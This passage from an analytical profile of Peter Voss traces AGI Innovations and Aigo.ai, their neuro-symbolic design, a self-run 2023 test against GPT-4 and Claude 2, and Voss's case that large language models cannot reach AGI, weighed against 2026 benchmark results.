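Voss responded by separating the research from the business. He formed AGI Innovations, also called AGi3, in early 2014 according to Futurism, or in 2013, the year he stopped running Smart Action, according to Lifeboat Foundation. He could easily have begun work before the company formally existed. The company had $4 million in funding. Emerj's interviewer wrote that Voss had "leveraged the success of Adaptive AI" to finance it, which could mean he used his own earnings or his record attracted investors.

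The company planned a 30-month project to bring together a2i2's earlier results and extend them into a prototype of a next-generation AGI engine. One aim was deep natural language understanding, which involves working out what a sentence means in context instead of looking for keywords, as simpler systems do. The project would combine this with the perceptual grounding that Voss had considered essential in 2002, and would also explore metacognition. A telephone agent can do without grounding and metacognition, so call-centre clients had no reason to pay for research into them.

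The $4 million budget, spread over 30 months, comes to $1.6 million a year, enough for only about ten people if each cost $160,000 in pay and overheads.

If the project began when the company did, it should have ended in the second half of 2016. Its known result is Aigo, a prototype personal assistant that became the basis of a new company in 2017. According to a Lifeboat Foundation profile, Aigo has a deep understanding of language, has short-term and long-term memory, and can learn during a conversation, use context and reason. The profile gives no test results. It also describes no senses through which Aigo could connect words to things, so there is little sign that the project achieved perceptual grounding.

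The new prototype was the same kind of product that a2i2 had built by 2008, though it may well have been far more capable. Voss had told Emerj that near-human AI might be ready for the market in 18 months or three years. Around 2019 his new company turned to call-centre work again.

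## Aigo.ai and the return to AGI research

According to AGI Innovations' *AIGO*, a 2016 slide presentation with a demonstration, the engine behind Aigo had taken about 100 person-years of work over some 15 years, and the team had ten people. Most of the effort went into the parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence. One example in the slides is "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", where a program has to decide who was wearing the pajamas.

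Voss founded Aigo.ai in about 2017 with Srini Pagidyala. In June 2018 the two were promoting a private personal assistant that used a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), according to trentlapinski's *Personal AI Assistant On Blockchain* (2018). Voss's later papers and plans don't include the blockchain, but he still wants to sell an assistant that belongs to its user.

By around 2019 the company had an AGI prototype that gave "several impressive demos", as Voss wrote in his blog post *The Secret is Out*. Investors then wanted a product, so the staff added many hand-written rules about language, logic and each client's business to make the engine dependable enough for call centres. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) called this kind of shortcut the "Narrow AI Trap", and Voss says Aigo entered it knowingly.

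### Valentine's Day at 1-800-Flowers

By October 2021 Voss was offering companies "chatbots with brains", according to Prodigy's *Peter Voss Talks about Using AGI to Build Chatbots with Brains* (2021). The "brain" included a separate memory for each of a client's customers. If someone bought birthday chocolates for a niece, the chatbot could suggest chocolates the next year without mixing their details with anyone else's. Voss told Intel that the system did this for 20 million people at 1-800-Flowers, whose sister brands include Harry & David and the Popcorn Factory.

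Voss said in Boom Room's video interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong* that 1-800-Flowers normally hired 3,000 temporary workers for two weeks around Valentine's Day. Aigo took over the chat support and automated 90% of it. Setting this up took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work, because the engine could not read the manuals and learn the job itself. The podcast Winning with AI had earlier described the same job as "replacing 3,000 agents". That stronger claim would hold only if nearly all the temporary workers handled chats and the chatbot did all their work. No figures from 1-800-Flowers itself have turned up.

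Decagon, another AI firm, now describes the flower company as a client in *How 1-800-Flowers.com® delivers customer care during life’s most meaningful moments*. Decagon may have taken over Aigo's work, since Aigo has stopped pursuing that business.

Aigo returned to research gradually. In August 2023 it had recently begun a project to remove the hand-written rules and restore vision, and in 2024 Voss described an AGI division working alongside the commercial one. In late 2024 he put the commercial business on hold. In the Boom Room interview he said he had made that decision about 18 months earlier, which dates the interview to about spring 2026. He was still chief executive then, and nothing found from after the interview suggests that anyone has replaced him.

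### How Aigo would learn about Tina

As in the 2002 design, a single network stores everything the system learns as lists of features. Voss and Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade worked out a version in which the system builds concepts from these lists in levels. It might recognise one dog as Rover, group Rover with others under "dog", and place dogs under "animal". Each list can be as long as its concept requires. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) contrasts this with LLMs, whose lists have a fixed length and come from patterns in text.

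Voss calls the current version INSA, for integrated neuro-symbolic architecture. "Neuro" refers to matching patterns that are similar but not identical, and "symbolic" to reasoning by explicit logic. Both work on the same stored knowledge, so the system can switch between them without passing data from one program to another. Another part monitors the system's thinking for states such as surprise, certainty, confusion and boredom.

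Aigo does not use backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. In backpropagation, a program measures the error in a network's prediction, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, contributed to the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly. Since the same weights store many different things, training on new material can damage what the network already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Voss avoids it by adding or changing individual items in Aigo's network.

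Suppose a user tells Aigo, "Tina wants a dog and a cat." The published design implies roughly the following steps. The system finds nobody called Tina in its network, so it creates an entry for her, links it to "person", and records that she wants a dog and a cat. When the user adds, "Actually, Tina only wants a cat," the system finds the conflict with what it has stored and cancels the link to the dog. It could keep the old wish as something Tina used to want, since Earley Information Science reports that Voss's envisioned network can hold contradictions. If the user knows two Tinas, the monitoring part should register confusion and prompt the system to ask which one.

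A month later, someone asks whether Tina wants an animal. The system follows the links from Tina to "cat" and from "cat" to "animal", and answers yes.

An LLM could answer the same question during the original conversation, because both sentences would be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. But the conversation would not change its weights, so in a new conversation it would have no information about Tina unless other software had saved it and supplied it again.

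This kind of learning requires a fast network because each new sentence involves many look-ups. Voss and Jovanović reported that Aigo's network performed a million searches in 446 milliseconds, while Neo4j, a commercial graph database, took more than 12 minutes. Part of the gap probably comes from the time taken to send each request to a separate program, and avoiding that delay is a fair reason to build the network into the system. The result does not show whether Aigo stores the right information.

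### The August 2023 test

The sentences about Tina come from the only test of Aigo against LLMs in the two papers. At the end of August 2023, Voss and Jovanović gave 419 simple statements, some of them related, to Aigo, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, then asked 737 questions. An answer counted as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and based on the right statement. Aigo started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red".

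| System | Context window | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aigo | Not applicable | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 100,000 tokens | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | 8,000 tokens | Under 1% |

Voss and Jovanović wrote that GPT-4 "was unable to perform the test", so its score probably reflects the set-up more than its understanding. If each statement took about ten tokens (words or parts of words), all 419 would have fitted into GPT-4's window, but hundreds of questions and answers in the same conversation would have pushed them out. A fairer comparison would have repeated the statements with each batch of questions. Claude 2 had a much larger window, so its low score is better evidence that LLMs of the time had trouble keeping track of many small facts.

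Neither 88.89% nor 35.33% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 737. The nearest possible scores are 88.87% and 35.28%. Voss and Jovanović may have averaged the scores for several groups of questions or left some questions out. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking.

A bigger weakness is that Aigo's developers ran the test themselves. In the same paper, they recommended that an outside party design such benchmarks, so that the tests cover what a system should be able to do rather than what it can do. The version they tested had no vision and still relied on the rules that Aigo has since removed, so its score can't be assumed to hold for the present engine.

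### Teaching a machine like a child

*The Secret is Out* is undated, but Voss wrote it "just over a year" after launching the new project, so it dates from around the turn of 2025–26. Aigo then had 12 staff, most of whom had worked on the project for at least eight years. They had removed the hand-written rules and specialised code from the commercial engine and restored vision and other senses.

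About half the staff are what Voss calls "AI psychologists", with backgrounds in linguistics, education or cognitive psychology. They write lessons and tests for each stage of development, starting with the simplest ideas, which later ones build on. When they find a bad lesson, they correct it and retrain the system from scratch, which takes anywhere from a few minutes to an hour or two. They then run more than 20,000 lines of tests to check that the new version still responds as well as the old one.

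Voss says the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- to four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and with no spending on cloud computing. The team was working towards the level of a five-year-old. He expects the system to learn largely by itself once it reaches about the level of an eight- to ten-year-old, and eventually to study for any job that a person can do remotely. It would run on one ordinary computer.

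Voss has not published the scores behind the comparison with children. Performance on a set of lessons is also a poor measure of a small child's abilities, because children constantly apply what they know to things nobody taught them. Voss once criticised the Cyc project for having people enter knowledge by hand. His lessons differ from Cyc's facts only if the system begins to learn for itself. Independent learning is therefore the most important result, and it is still several stages away in his plan.

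Voss says he needs about 50 more people to reach adult level in 18 to 24 months. At $160,000 a year each in pay and overheads, a team of 62 would cost about $10 million a year, a modest sum for an AI company. He sees no fundamental theoretical or technical obstacle and describes the remaining work as engineering. That is hard to accept, because the system is at the level of a small child and nobody knows whether the method will still work with an adult's knowledge, where each new fact can conflict with far more of what the system has stored.

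Voss also writes that the commercial technology has generated more than $100 million in revenue. He does not break the figure down by company or year. He presents the history since 2002 as one continuous effort, so the total probably includes sales by SmartAction, which he stopped running in 2013, as well as Aigo's.

Later sources show a search for money more clearly than technical progress. In June 2025, the Are We Here Yet Podcast (2025) invited listeners to invest in Aigo. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), which announced a talk by Voss in Austin on 20 February, described the engine as "now being upgraded to full human-level general intelligence". In the Boom Room interview, he was seeking a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of investment, and was talking to a robotics company. He thought Aigo could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he got the money,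 so the deadline moves back until he does. No announcement of a completed round, or of a system at five-year-old level, has turned up since.

In the Boom Room interview he also called the idea that AI will kill everyone "nonsense", repeating his 2005 argument about evolved drives.

### Why Voss thinks LLMs are a dead end

In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Voss bases his case on a definition of AGI. It must learn "incrementally, in real time, by itself", and must reliably do any cognitive task that a competent person can, including discovering new knowledge. Developers train an LLM in bulk, which Voss says cost more than $100 million for GPT-4, and then release a model that users cannot change. A longer context window, or software that looks up documents, gives the model more to read but does not change the model itself.

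Voss also says that LLMs form concepts badly. He told Intel that in word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers, "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because writers often mention dogs and cats together. The example is weak evidence about current LLMs, which compute a word's representation from the surrounding text, whereas word2vec gives a word the same numbers wherever it occurs.

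His argument about reliability is that errors compound. A system that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time will complete eight steps without a mistake only 66% of the time. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the system never corrects an error. If it corrected half of them, its success rate would rise to 82%. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how well a model can check its own work, and Voss doubts that LLMs can do this.

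Voss also compares the brain's 20 watts with the 20 gigawatts of AI data centres, but the data centres serve many people at once. Divided among a billion users, 20 gigawatts would be 20 watts each. His comparison of training data is stronger, since a child learns to speak from millions of words, whereas LLMs need trillions.

### What the 2026 results change

In the Boom Room interview, Voss said that a simple test for AGI is whether a system can learn and carry out a new task as easily as a person, and that LLMs "fall dramatically short of that". Within months, LLMs were doing well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this ability. It puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions in words, so the system has to discover the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September 2026, and on 96% of levels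 it used fewer actions than the median person, according to AGI Society. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

These scores refute the claim that LLMs can't learn unfamiliar tasks from a little experience. Voss's objection about discovery doesn't hold up either. In September, as AGI Society noted, OpenAI reported that an internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and verified it. Voss told Boom Room that coding models improved his own team's productivity by perhaps 10%, because the team's code was unlike anything written before. That may be true of his code, but it no longer supports the general claim that LLMs fail at new problems.

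The results do not answer Voss's objection about lasting learning. The large gain from the adapter suggests that the model learned by keeping its earlier reasoning available, which is the kind of external memory he discounts. Solving a new environment this way does not show that the model would retain the skill for a different task next month. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score does not prove AGI. The results also do not address how much training data the model needs.

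Other researchers recognise the problem. Wu, Luo and colleagues wrote in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) that LLMs need updates to stay current but are too expensive to retrain often. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning and data efficiency among the problems on which LLMs have made no progress.

Voss goes further and says that LLMs can never learn incrementally while they depend on backpropagation. He relies on *Trends and Challenges of Real-time Learning in Large Language Models*, his review with Jovanović of more than 200 papers. *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) cites this review. But a review of unsuccessful attempts can't prove that success is impossible, and backpropagation can update a network after a single example. The difficulty is doing so with little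 computation and without damaging what the network has already learned. Wu and colleagues surveyed several ways of updating models after their original training.

Voss told Intel that he would reconsider which path might lead to AGI if someone could train a model in bulk and then update the model itself in real time. He already sees a use for LLMs in his own approach, as a source of common-sense knowledge that Aigo could cross-check and as a tool it could call on, for example to write a poem.

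A search found no published results from Aigo on any public benchmark. Voss and Jovanović argued in 2023 that existing benchmarks are poorly suited to an early AGI because they reward specialised skills and wide knowledge that it would lack. This objection is reasonable for professional exams but applies much less to ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, the ability Voss considers central to intelligence.
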